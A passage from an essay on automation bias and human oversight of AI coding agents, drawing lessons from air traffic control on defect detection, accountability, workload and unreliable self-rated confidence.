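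The result depends heavily on which faults the testers plant. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 8 percent of the silent defects in one task and 75 percent in another. Their alertness may also have varied, since they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. A company could therefore get a good score by planting easy faults or testing people who are expecting them. A bad score is more informative, because people who miss faults under these conditions will probably miss them in ordinary work.

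Accountability should also follow actual control. NASA's 2012 rules and the international rules on TCAS both excuse controllers for some things they can't control. A developer who approves code they can't evaluate is in a worse position, because they may have to answer for a defect they had little chance of finding. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them. The division matters because the company that builds the system designs the screen, but the company using it often decides how many cases one person must review in an hour.

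However, supervisors have less reason to try to understand the software if they are excused whenever they fail to. Companies might also blame the software to avoid responsibility. It is probably best to hold the organisation accountable for giving supervisors enough time, information and training, and the supervisors accountable for how they use them. Air traffic control already works partly in this way, since the organisation that employs the controllers is also accountable for the system they work in.

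The poor results of the third stage in 2012 are also a reason to be careful with intermediate arrangements, where software does much of the work but a person remains responsible for all of it. Traffic had probably grown faster than the help the software gave controllers. Developers could have a similar problem if they use a dashboard to take on more agents without getting better at correcting them. Reviewing can also take longer than it first appears, as developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when an agent fixed one problem, they had to review the code again in case it had changed something else.

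This is the least certain of the lessons, because it rests on one team of controllers, and the heavier traffic may have mattered more than the tools. It does not show that full automation is safer, because NASA's software had a narrow task and clear limits, and a general AI agent given the same freedom could fail in many more ways. For most agents, an intermediate arrangement may be the best available. The sensible precaution is to keep the workload constant when introducing a new tool, and to increase it only after measuring how many mistakes people miss.

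Those measurements can't come from the supervisors' own ratings. Participants in the coding experiment, like controllers in the monitoring experiments, often misjudged how well they had done. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

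Some self-ratings are still useful. Participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the code at an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The ratings were useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who generally rated themselves highly had not necessarily checked more. If a supervisor reports checking less thoroughly than usual, a second person should probably review the work. A high rating doesn't justify skipping that review when a mistake would be serious.
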